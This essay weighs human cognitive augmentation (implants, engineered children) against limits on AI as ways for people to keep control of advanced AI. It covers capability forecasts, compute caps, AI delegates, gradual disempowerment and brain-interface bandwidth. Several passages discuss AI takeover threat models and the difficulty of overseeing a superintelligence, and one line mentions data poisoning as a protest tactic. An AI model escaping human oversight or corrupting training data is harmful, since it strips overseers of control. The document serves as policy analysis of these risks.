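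A halt doesn't fully remove the difficulty. Benson-Tilsen separates "Red" research, which scales up proven methods in large data centres, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas and needs little more than ordinary computers and conversation. Inspectors can find a data centre by its chips and electricity use, but they would struggle to find a few theorists with laptops, and augmentation speeds up theoretical work most. Regulation probably wouldn't speed up as much, because it depends on explaining the danger to many people and giving them time to take it in. A longer halt would also mean more augmented people who could find a way around it.

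He answers the reversal test by arguing that today's level of intelligence may be special because institutions have adapted to it. Parents, teachers and regulators know roughly how to persuade, support and restrain people of ordinary ability. They might do all three badly with someone far outside the usual range.

Augmented people might also be more capable but no wiser. Benson-Tilsen compares them to a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* describes a related argument by the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu that cognitive enhancement would speed up science and so help malicious people build new weapons of mass destruction. However, Benson-Tilsen had argued in part 1 that wisdom and judgement are themselves difficult mental work, which more intelligence should improve.

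A commenter on part 2 doubted this, arguing that millions of people have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them are trying to do anything about the danger from AI, so intelligence may add little to strategic judgement. Many of those people may simply disagree about the danger, which weakens the objection. Still, it suggests that the group would have to be chosen largely for judgement and character, and Benson-Tilsen thinks that limiting augmentation to morally good people is largely infeasible and ethically fraught. He assumes that augmentation would be open to everyone.

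## The case that augmented people would be overtaken, and the dates on each side

Without a halt to AI development, augmented people would have to keep up with AI systems that go on improving. Shulman, replying to McCaleb in March 2023, thought they could keep up for a few weeks or months at most. He argued that once AI systems do AI research, they will improve rapidly while human brains stay much the same. The human part of a hybrid would contribute less and less, until the hybrid was effectively an AI system. He also thought that slow thinking holds people back more than slow communication with computers, so a faster link wouldn't solve the problem.

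Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, and an AI module can take over all but one hour of thinking. If the module works 100 times as fast as she does, the two together finish in about 65 minutes. An AI system that could do the whole job at that speed would finish in six. Speeding up the module further barely helps, because she still needs an hour for her part. She is worth waiting for until an AI system can do that part as well as she would, but after that anyone in a hurry will leave her out.

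Commenters on *We have to Upgrade* pointed to a related idea, the "cyborg period". In each field, people first do better than AI, then people with AI do better than AI alone, and finally AI alone does best. Shulman's weeks or months are a guess at how long the middle period would last once AI is advanced.

He still saw some value in augmentation if enough people had it before AGI arrived, because they might make better early decisions, especially about how to align the first AGI systems. But he doubted that the available methods would achieve much by then. Much of the variation in human ability arises while the brain is developing, which makes large gains difficult in adults, and engineered children take decades to grow up. An advanced AI system could quickly develop upgrades itself, including whole brain emulation. If it were aligned, people might get everything McCaleb wants, only later.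 But they would already have made the most important decisions with their current brains, and they would get the upgrade only if the system provided it.

### The cyborg horse

Yudkowsky and Soares give the same answer in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, another page on the website for their book. They compare augmented people to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year of the Model T Ford. A cyborg horse could in principle keep up with the fastest racing car, but nobody would have built one before the racing car existed, or at about the same time, even with a head start of two to twenty years on the first mass-market car.

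The comparison shows that something can be possible and still arrive too late to matter. It doesn't prove that this will happen to augmentation, because it assumes that AI is close to its Model T and that augmentation is in its infancy. Yudkowsky and Soares support the second assumption separately, by claiming that scientists are still far from decoding how brains store thoughts and skills. If governments halted AI development, augmentation researchers would have as long as they needed, which is why the two favour pursuing augmentation during a halt.

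A hybrid also differs from the horse that was overtaken by the car, because it includes the AI that would otherwise overtake it. The hybrid could then keep up with AI, but its human part might contribute nothing. This is Shulman's objection again, and I think it is the harder one to answer.

The comparison also treats people and AI as competitors in a race. People who rode horses could set speed limits for cars without owning a fast horse, because they understood what cars were doing and cars had no plans of their own. Someone overseeing a superintelligent system might have neither advantage, so she would need more ability than the riders did, though perhaps less than it would take to win the race.

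### Speed, copies, hardware and testing

Yudkowsky and Soares ask what good it would do a person to control ten computers by thought if an AI system could control a million, ten thousand times faster. The numbers are illustrative. At that speed, the system would do about a week's thinking while its overseer thought for a minute. She could make it wait while she read its plan, but a rival company that didn't make its own system wait would get ahead.

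The ease of copying AI systems may matter as much as their speed. A company that has trained one capable system can run as many copies as it has chips for, and every copy starts with what the original learned. Each additional augmented person must have an operation or, if augmented before birth, grow up, and each then needs years of education.

Computing hardware is also easier to add to a machine than to a brain, because the skull limits the brain's size, while a company can build more data centres. An implant would give its user access to extra chips, but the company could use those chips to run an AI system without a person, so the user would have to contribute something that the chips alone would not.

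The difference in testing time gets less attention, but it probably has the largest effect on the dates. Developers can alter an AI system, test it and discard the change if it fails. Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026) describes the equivalent for adult brains, in which a researcher tries an intervention on a volunteer, waits a year and has one data point. (Reprogenetics is his word for germline engineering.) The researcher needs a test of ability that the volunteer can't improve at through practice alone. A real gain might take years to show up, because the volunteer would have to learn to think in new ways. Animal studies can help establish whether an intervention is safe, but they don't help much in finding out whether it raises intelligence, since nobody has a measure of animal intelligence that carries over well to people.

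Benson-Tilsen expects that each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes could take several years of research. One commenter on McCaleb's post guessed that really interesting uses would need at least a thousand times as many electrodes as Neuralink's thousand or so. That would require three tenfold increases, which would take nine years at three years each. Researchers would still have to work out how to use the electrodes.

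### Where the 2023 estimates came from

McCaleb expected people to keep control for six more years. He expected AGI in three or four years, in 2026 or 2027, and loss of control two or three years after that, in about 2029. He expected an upgrade to take 15 years, until 2038, which would be nine years too late. He put very large error bars on the upgrade date and smaller ones on the AGI date.

Commenters who replied expected upgrades to take even longer, which would widen the gap. One put the probability of an upgrade within 15 years at "essentially zero". He argued that researchers have no method that reliably makes chimpanzees much smarter, and that even if they had one, adapting it for people, reviewing the ethics and testing it would probably take the whole 15 years. He could imagine upgrades within 30 years if there were radical breakthroughs, but mostly if superintelligence came first.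 The commenter who left a neuroscience PhD had once hoped for substantial enhancement in 15 to 30 years but had come to expect it to take 50 to 75.

### What AI systems could do by late 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long human testers took. In METR's original plot, this length doubled every four months, an eightfold increase in a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. The update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

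The models kept improving on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but they did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People can still add something to this kind of work, so the middle period that Shulman expected to be short has not ended, and it may barely have begun for the hardest judgements.

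A second METR study bears more directly on his argument, because it concerns AI that speeds up AI research. METR spent August to October inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Staff said they mostly used the models as assistants.

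That looks like an early form of the feedback Shulman described, but outsiders can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also warns that its index covers easily verified tasks, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

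According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its agents' estimated success rate rose between March and October 2026 from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI's September post gives March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. The agents would have to improve a lot in 17 months to meet it, because they still fail at about two-thirds of the longer tasks, none of which would take a person more than a working day. However, their success rate on those tasks nearly tripled in the previous seven months.

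### Fast and slow forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts within days of METR's study. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than replace its AI systems with the best human researchers in the world. They also put the chance of AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

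The forecasters' own surprise is a reason for caution. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model implied a chance below 4 per cent of a speed-up this large by November. Their views could shift as far again, in either direction. Their record also suggests that they somewhat overestimate the speed of progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure that later data raised to about 75 per cent. If the new forecast is too fast by the same proportion, a superhuman researcher expected at the end of 2027 would arrive in 2028. The commentator TheZvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of one arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

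Naam, the technologist who told Urban in 2017 that implants for healthy people might be fifty years away, is also sceptical of AI forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that benchmarks favour tasks that are more clear-cut than real work. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time in actual use grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

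Benson-Tilsen sees no convincing case for putting the probability of AGI within 15 years above 80 per cent, because he thinks today's systems got most of their skill by copying what people had already worked out. He also thinks faster coding won't speed up the most important research much.

Some forecasters expect AGI much later. A forecaster with a median of 2050, for instance, thinks it is as likely to arrive after that year as before.

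None of these dates establishes how quickly AI would pull ahead afterwards, which is what Shulman's "weeks or months" refers to. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he previously thought, but he is only moderately more confident that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. More capable systems supply more research labour, but they still need computing power to run experiments, and a shortage of it could slow the acceleration. A twofold speed-up shows that this limit hasn't stopped progress yet, but it could later.

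A slower take-off would give augmented people longer to be useful, but it wouldn't help them keep up. If the length of the tasks an AI system can complete doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold in two years, and one trial of a new implant could easily take that long.

### The dates for implants and engineered children

The implant companies' dates have slipped or are distant. In 2017 Musk estimated that healthy people would be using an implant by 2025 to 2027, but the only people who have one are still participants in trials, which test whether paralysed people can use a computer. A device meant to improve reasoning would need separate trials on healthy volunteers, with the waiting that Benson-Tilsen describes. Merge Labs expects its work to take decades, and the earliest current date is 2035, Bashkansky's estimate for AI as a sixth sense.

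Forecasts for biological enhancement are later. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks runaway biological enhancement will most likely come in the last decades of this century. Benson-Tilsen is more hopeful about germline engineering but accepts that it would be "almost totally useless" if AGI came within 15 years. When he proposed it as a cause for donors in *New cause area* (2026), a commenter objected that an enhanced child would need at least 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. Benson-Tilsen answered that 15 to 20 might be enough, since von Neumann was making significant contributions to mathematics at about 20.

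If the technology were ready by mid-2030, which is a generous assumption, a child conceived then would be born in early 2031. She would start research between 2051 and 2056 by the commenter's estimate, or between 2046 and 2051 by Benson-Tilsen's.

Under the fast forecast, a superhuman AI researcher will exist three years before the child is conceived. Even if it arrives ten years later than forecast, she will be six.

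If the median date for AGI is 2050, she has a real chance. AGI would be as likely as not to have arrived by the end of that year, when she was 19. She would then need time to solve a problem that everyone before her had failed to solve, and the odds that AGI had still not arrived would fall with each year she took.

Benson-Tilsen replies that late help can still be worth a lot. Suppose that AGI has the same chance of arriving in each year, that it would be a catastrophe, and that augmented people will eventually make the world safe. Bringing that moment forward from year 50 to year 40 prevents the catastrophe if AGI would have arrived in between. With an annual chance *p*, the benefit is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰ − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. He works it out for 5 and 10 per cent, and the last row extends the sum to a faster forecast:

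| Chance of AGI each year | Median wait | Risk avoided by acting ten years sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 5.2 percentage points |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 1.0 percentage point |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 0.01 percentage points |

Raising the chance of human survival by even one percentage point is worth a great deal, so his case holds if the median wait is seven years, but it fails if the wait is three. The calculation also assumes that augmentation would work. He is unsure it would help, and that doubt should reduce every figure in the last column.

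### What could change the order

Slowing AI development is the most direct way to give augmentation more time. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. TheZvi reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better, and has warned that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has published a second essay on pacing AI development that lists five things he thinks legislation should include. According to TheZvi, in *AI #197*, Anthropic has taken some steps towards those aims, and OpenAI has agreed to some form of embedded outside evaluators. OpenAI has also proposed tracking progress by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. So far these are all proposals or voluntary measures by companies.

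Slowing AI development would give people much less time than halting it. If a superhuman researcher is one year away, developing AI at half speed would make it two. To delay it until the child conceived in 2030 turns 20, developers would have to slow down by a factor of about 24, which is practically a halt. Delaying it until McCaleb's upgrade in 2038 would still require a factor of about 12.

The former neuroscience student thought that a given amount of effort would lengthen the delay more than it would shorten the research, so they worked on buying time. Benson-Tilsen says that bringing the solution forward by a year is worth as much as making the pause last a year longer. Both could be right, since few people work on augmentation and the first few might achieve a lot. Shulman suggested a use for brain devices that would help with the delay and wouldn't require anyone to get smarter or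 keep up with AI. American and Chinese leaders might use them to verify that they were telling each other the truth about an AI treaty. That would need a reliable lie detector and leaders willing to wear it.

AI could also speed up the neuroscience, and McCaleb listed this first among his ways to shorten the wait. It could design electrodes, analyse recordings and propose experiments. But it couldn't make a volunteer's brain adapt in a day, so each result would still take the year that Benson-Tilsen expects. AI research has fewer such waits, so the same tools would probably speed it up more. One commenter on McCaleb's post thought "we're already dead" by the time AI could add even ten IQ points to alignment researchers' brains.

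Progress in neuroscience might help AI developers. Shulman worried that understanding the algorithms in parts of the brain could let someone build AGI before anyone had emulated a particular person. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly worry that a partial account of the format of thoughts might be enough to inspire AI researchers while biologists were still working on the rest. A halt that covered only data centres and chips would leave this route open. Governments that funded brain research to produce better overseers would have to decide which results to publish.

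## The case for leaving people as they are and limiting AI

The argument for augmentation assumes that people cannot govern AI systems whose reasoning they cannot follow. Someone can accept that and conclude that nobody should build such systems. People could then govern AI with the abilities they already have, without implants or engineered genomes. Yudkowsky and Soares also want to stop AI development, but they would use the time to find a safe way to superintelligence. People who would leave the brain unaltered hope that limiting AI will be enough.

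### Which systems to forbid and which to allow

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) compares a person commanding a superintelligence to a fern commanding General Motors. The bylaws could require the company to do what the fern wants, but the company acts too fast and in too many ways for that requirement to have any effect. He cites another of Ashby's ideas, the law of requisite variety, by which a controller needs roughly as many possible responses as the thing it controls has ways to vary. The law rules out less than he suggests, since a passenger can control a taxi by giving one address if the driver willingly does the rest. But the passenger has to trust the driver, and Aguirre thinks nobody knows how to make an AI system care about what people want.

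He sees the greatest danger in systems that combine autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them well). Only people have all three now, so a system that matched them on all three could replace them outright. He would prevent superintelligence with an international cap on computation and discourage AGI mainly through liability law.

Under the cap, a model's output could draw on at most 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, including those used to train the model, and a system could run at no more than 10²⁰ operations a second. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the limit on total operations is about 50 times higher. The effect of the speed limit depends on the model. By Aguirre's estimates, a model like GPT-4 needs at most 10¹⁶ operations a second to keep up with human reading and writing, so the limit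 would let it run 10,000 times faster. But o3, a later OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, would have needed about 10²⁰ operations a second to match people's speed on a set of abstract puzzles. The cap would hold a system like o3 to roughly human speed until someone made it more efficient.

Very few companies make the necessary hardware, which would make limits on AI easier to enforce. One firm, ASML, builds the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. A regulator could require chips that stop working unless it keeps renewing their licence. It could also check where a chip is by timing its replies to signed messages, since no reply travels faster than light.

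Better algorithms would make the cap less effective. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for the same performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If AI in general improved at that rate, after five years a developer could do with 10²⁷ operations what had once taken about 10²⁹. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap and inspecting smaller and smaller groups of chips.

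The liability rules would make a company pay for any harm done by a system with all three properties, even if the company wasn't at fault, and its executives could face criminal charges. A company could avoid this by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or by guaranteeing that people could control it. Lawsuits won't deter a developer who expects to win the race and answer to nobody. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale harm, but still wants it because legislators could adopt it before they had built a licensing system.

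He calls the systems that would remain legal Tool AI. AlphaFold, for example, is superhuman at one task, predicting the shapes of proteins, and took about 1/100,000 as much computation as GPT-4. Companies could also sell general systems that answer questions without acting, or personal assistants that act but have limited abilities. Developers could combine several such parts into a more capable whole if people could monitor and understand how the parts worked together.

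Aguirre thinks people can probably manage these tools as long as the tools stay about as capable as the best systems of March 2025. By November 2026 the best systems could complete much longer tasks, at least where a computer can check the answer. He warned that it is exceedingly difficult to take back a system once companies have released it. A government that adopted his plan now would have to withdraw systems people already use, or accept tools more capable than those he was fairly confident people could manage.

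### The bioengineering of humans as a precedent

Aguirre lists the bioengineering of humans among the things governments have already restrained, alongside eugenics, nuclear technology and space weapons. He uses the list to show that societies can refuse a technology they are able to develop. For example, no military has raised an army of cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, although he thinks one probably could. He says militaries decided against it without anyone having to stop them.

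Aguirre offers no survey of laws, and his example is an easier case than AI, because an engineered soldier would take about two decades to grow up, while AI companies expect to profit within a few years. He admits that great powers have rarely been kept from a technology they badly wanted. His plan therefore requires at least the United States and China to decide, each for its own reasons, that superintelligence would not serve their interests.

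He says much less against augmentation than his title suggests. He lists "human upgrades" and mind uploads among the technologies people hope superintelligence will deliver, and says they have huge benefits and immense risks. In his view, people would probably have to let AI systems manage these technologies if they arrived suddenly. This objection applies to getting upgrades quickly from a superintelligence but not to slow work by human researchers, so someone could support both his limits and Benson-Tilsen's germline engineering.

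### Torres's objection to merging

The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, objects to the goal of merging people with AI. Torres does not object to pacemakers, cochlear implants or electrodes that ease Parkinson's disease, because these enhance "humanity as humanity". But Torres thinks the merge that Altman describes would replace people with digital beings that have no bodies, never age and share memories so freely that they blur into one another. Torres calls the belief that such beings will and should own the future "digital eschatology", and describes the merge as a project to move the species into a digital era "whether you and I want this or not".

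Torres expects the owners of the computers to decide who may join, and doesn't expect them to admit the public. People who chose to stay out would also lose their say. Torres quotes Kurzweil's warning that people who choose not to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". Anyone who proposes augmentation as a way for people to keep a share in governing AI has to explain how those who decline it would keep theirs.

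Part of the argument depends on what "humanity" means. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, points out that some writers count any posthuman descendants as human. By that definition, *Homo sapiens* could die out without human extinction, as long as it left successors. A promise that humanity will stay in control could then be kept even if no biological people were left.

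Torres overstates what Altman has written. Altman called uploading the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge, and he has described much milder ones. He presented the merge as a way to avoid conflict, whereas Torres claims that, by Altman's own account, most people will be enslaved and then eliminated. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* quotes Altman's hope for "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". The objection about consent is stronger, because Altman thinks the merge probably cannot be stopped, in which case it makes no difference whether anyone agrees to it. The objection is weaker against an implant that people can refuse without losing their jobs or their votes.

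Torres also thinks people have already begun to merge with AI, without surgery. About two-thirds of Torres's 350 students raised their hands when asked whether they knew of a classmate who had used a chatbot to write an entire assignment. They could all have had the same classmate in mind, so the result doesn't show how many students did this. But if people do lose the habit of thinking a problem through, that is also a difficulty for Aguirre's plan, which relies on people being able to tell when their AI tools are wrong. Torres would fight the AI companies with boycotts, protests, regulation and data poisoning (corrupting the material that AI systems learn from).

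### Tools and delegates for unaugmented people

Unaugmented people would still have a lot to keep up with. Aguirre would give them tools that trace a claim to its original data, or that let someone question a summary of what a city's residents want. He also proposes personal assistants with a fiduciary duty to put their users' interests first, as a lawyer must do for her client.

*One Person, One Bot* (2025) extends the idea to an AI political delegate for every citizen. Like a lawyer, the delegate would pursue its owner's interests with expertise the owner lacks, rather than act as a copy of her. It could also read far more technical material than she could. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform on which AI agents, each starting from one person's views, deliberate when that person can't. It also acknowledges that any kind of representation has the drawback that people no longer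 make the decisions themselves.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) includes a survey on how important it is that such delegates are free from bias, withstand manipulation, maintain human diversity and change their minds only when the people they represent would. The last requirement is hard to meet for a delegate that acts like a lawyer. If it reads a long technical proposal that the person it represents never sees, it has to predict how she would have reacted to facts she doesn't know.

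Bias matters more in AI delegates than in individual voters, because many delegates might run on the same model. Suppose 52 per cent of citizens favour a strict rule on AI, and everyone votes through a delegate. If each delegate votes as its owner would 95 per cent of the time, the rule passes with 51.8 per cent. If the model is biased against regulation, and only supporters' delegates make mistakes, at the same 5 per cent rate, support falls to 49.4 per cent and the rule fails, even though every delegate is right at least 95 per cent of the time.

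The evidence for AI delegates so far comes from easier problems than governing AI. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews a theoretical study of participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. Delegates that had learned how absent voters usually voted produced results in line with full turnout. A delegate can learn from repeated votes on parks and roads, but it would have little to learn from on AI, because few citizens have ever voted on what an AI system may do.

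Owners also need a way to overrule their delegates. In the negotiation experiment in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), players could read a delegate's reasons and choose each turn whether to use it, but they could not veto its decision. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for better rules in administrative law, which governs agencies that know more than the legislatures and courts overseeing them and may drift from their original purpose. That law specifies when a legislature may delegate, what it may hand over and which procedures the agency must follow. Judges can usually understand an agency's reasons once somebody explains them, but Caputo warns that people may be unable to understand an AI system's decisions.

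A delegate able to judge a superintelligence's plans would need expert ability in many fields and the freedom to act alone. Aguirre wants to keep companies from building systems that combine the two. Delegates therefore fit his plan only if the systems they help to govern are limited too.

### What happens if institutions stop needing people

People could lose their influence even if AI systems stay obedient. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they could not run without people. People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but also simply by being needed. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP and pay for labour about 60 per cent, so businesses need people as customers and workers. States need people to pay taxes, staff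 the administration and fight wars, which has given governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even autocrats need most of the population to go along with them.

If AI systems did the work, a state could live on taxes from AI profits and would have little incentive to represent its citizens. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a company that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to one that didn't, and the winner could spend its profits on influencing the law. Kulveit and colleagues think people might grow richer for a while as their influence shrank. In the worst case, people would have to compete with AI systems for land and energy and could no longer afford necessities.

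David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". Wiblin suggested that people could own the AI systems and live on the profits. Duvenaud replied that the English aristocracy owned the land and had political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. He conceded that he couldn't rule out people collecting a small income forever. Retired people already keep their pensions and votes without working. But workers have retired parents and expect to retire themselves, so a government that abandoned pensioners would anger people it still needs.

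### Whether augmentation or the law could keep people needed

Augmentation would make people necessary again only if a hybrid could do some task that an AI system couldn't do more cheaply by itself. If Shulman is right, such tasks would disappear soon after AI became advanced, so augmentation would only postpone people's loss of leverage. Until then, employers and governments would need only the augmented people, and everyone else would have no more leverage than before. Musk's plan to offer a module to everybody would spread the benefit more widely, but the benefit wouldn't last any longer.

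Augmented people might also have leverage because they were better at organising and harder to deceive, even if no one needed their work. Duvenaud expects this to provoke repression. He told Wiblin that if 30 or 40 per cent of people had nothing to do but protest, a state that allowed today's freedoms would collapse. He also thinks people have been able to tolerate one another's freedom partly because their abilities are roughly equal. Augmenting only some people would make abilities less equal. Francis Fukuyama similarly argues that enhancement endangers equal rights.

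Legal limits on AI could keep people necessary by preventing anyone from building a full substitute for them. Aguirre cites economic modelling in which wages rise while machines take over parts of people's jobs, then collapse once machines can do nearly everything. He wants to cap AI before it reaches that point. Employers would then hire people because they had no adequate replacement, which would make jobs more secure than a hiring quota would. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power, whereas Aguirre's caps would interrupt that progress.

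The limits would have to be tight, because AI tools can replace workers too. Aguirre expects huge job losses over a period of years even without AGI, and suggests a basic income. People living on it would depend on a state that no longer needed their work.

Competition would also push governments to relax the limits. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist replacing people to lose out eventually to those who don't, and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this. An international agreement would reduce the pressure, since a country that complied would not fall behind, but the 2026 proposals to slow AI have produced only voluntary measures. Voters can still press for an agreement because employers and governments need them, but they will have much less to bargain with if they wait until AI systems have taken most of their jobs.

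## How much information can pass between a brain and a machine

An AI module would have to exchange information with the brain faster than a screen and keyboard do, or in a more useful form. People with paralysis have been speaking and typing through implants for several years, so researchers can now measure how fast information comes out of the brain. Researchers know much less about putting information in.

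### From a nerve cell to a word on a screen

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) followed a man who used a speech implant at home for most of two years. He has ALS, which destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles, and his speech is very hard to understand. In 2023 surgeons placed four small grids of 64 electrodes each in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. The electrodes pick up his brain activity when he tries to talk.

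Each electrode measures the voltage around it 30,000 times a second. When a nearby nerve cell fires, the voltage briefly dips, and the software counts a spike if the dip exceeds 4.5 times the electrode's typical signal level. Every 20 milliseconds, the software gives the decoder two updated numbers for each electrode, the spike count and the strength of the signal at the frequencies where spikes occur.

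The system turns nearly eight million voltage measurements into about one word each second. Its decoder is a neural network trained on the man's attempts to say sentences the researchers already knew. Every 80 milliseconds it produces a probability for each of the 39 basic sounds of American English, and for silence. A language model then finds the most likely words in a vocabulary of 125,000, based on those sounds and the usual order of English words. When he finishes a sentence, a larger language model helps choose among the best candidates, which typically takes a little under two seconds.

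Decoding speech from brain recordings relies heavily on the language model. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) reports that a better language model cut the share of wrong words from 23.8 to 17.4 per cent on the same recordings from an earlier patient. Such a model presumably helps least when someone says something unusual. Its mistakes can also look like normal English. For example, the man with ALS marked the decoded sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as only mostly correct.

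### Speech, typing and cursor control

In 2023, a woman with ALS reached 62 words a minute, with 23.8 per cent of words wrong using the 125,000-word vocabulary. With a 50-word vocabulary, 9.1 per cent were wrong. The previous record for any BCI was 18 words a minute. Willett and colleagues decoded signals from only two of the four electrode grids in her brain. The other two were in Broca's area, which scientists have long associated with speech, but they picked up almost no information about it. Another participant later reached a median of 78 words a minute with 25 per cent of words wrong, according to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*.

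Accuracy has improved a lot since then, but speed hasn't. The man in the study by Card and colleagues averaged 56 words a minute over more than 3,800 hours of use at home. Before the implant, he managed six or seven words a minute with a head-controlled mouse or a human interpreter. With the implant, he has kept a full-time job.

Card and colleagues also report accuracy above 99 per cent, but the patient reached it while reading prompted sentences aloud at about 31 words a minute, not 56. When he mouthed the words silently, he averaged about 50 words a minute and 96.5 per cent were right. In his own conversations, 53 per cent of sentences came out exactly right, he corrected another 13 per cent, and 26 per cent were mostly right. These results come from only one patient, and the implant might work better or worse in someone else.

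Trying to speak is tiring for people with paralysis, so Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, asked participants to imagine saying sentences instead. With a 50-word vocabulary, the decoder got 14 to 33 per cent of words wrong for three participants. With 125,000 words, it got 26 to 54 per cent wrong for two. The researchers also asked participants to think about, for example, a favourite film quotation, without telling them to put it into sentences for the decoder. The output was mostly gibberish, with an occasional plausible phrase. This is reassuring for privacy, but it is far from what a module would need to detect a problem before its user has put it into words.

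People have also typed by attempting to move their fingers on an imaginary keyboard. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that one participant reached 22 words a minute with 1.6 per cent of words wrong. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that Neuralink's participants have typed at up to 40 words a minute and that the company is aiming for 140 in a new speech trial.

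Researchers measure cursor control by how quickly someone can hit targets. Card and colleagues used a grid of 196 squares, so each correct choice carries about 7.6 bits (log₂ 196), and the man's score of 2.9 bits a second means about one correct choice every 2.6 seconds. Neuralink claims much better results. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) collects figures the company published in January 2026, in which several participants reached the 8 to 10 bits a second that healthy people average with a mouse, and one passed 10 within a week. These are the company's own figures for its best users and may not be typical.

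Neuralink had implanted three people by the end of 2024 and 21 by January 2026. On 25 November 2026 it put the number at "30+" (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). That day it also announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial in people with ALS, the kind of trial a company needs before it can ask to sell a device. The agency has not approved the implant itself. Neuralink's participants make up roughly a third of the hundred or so people worldwide who have received an implanted BCI.

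### Converting words into bits

English text carries only about one bit per character, because a reader can guess most letters from the ones before. A word averages about six characters, including the space. The woman in the 2023 study produced 62 words a minute, which works out to 62 × 6 ÷ 60, or about 6 bits a second, before deducting errors.

| Activity | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
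| Speech implant, 2023 | 62 | 6.2 |
| Speech implant in home use, 2026 | 56 | 5.6 |
| Typing implant, Brown University's faster participant | 22 | 2.2 |
| Typing with Neuralink's implant, best reported | 40 | 4 |
| Moving a cursor with a speech implant | – | 2.9 |
| Moving a cursor with Neuralink's implant, best reported | – | over 10 |
| Healthy person using a mouse | – | 8 to 10 |
| Ordinary conversation | 160 | 16 |
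| Silent reading | 250 | 25 |

The cursor figures aren't strictly comparable with the others, because hitting a random square involves no grammar or meaning. Still, a healthy person would gain almost nothing by replacing their voice or mouse with any of these implants.

In *Clinical Study*, the implant maker Paradromics claims a far higher rate for its Connexus device, more than 200 bits a second. This benchmark measures how much information the hardware collects, and it doesn't establish that a person could communicate at that rate.

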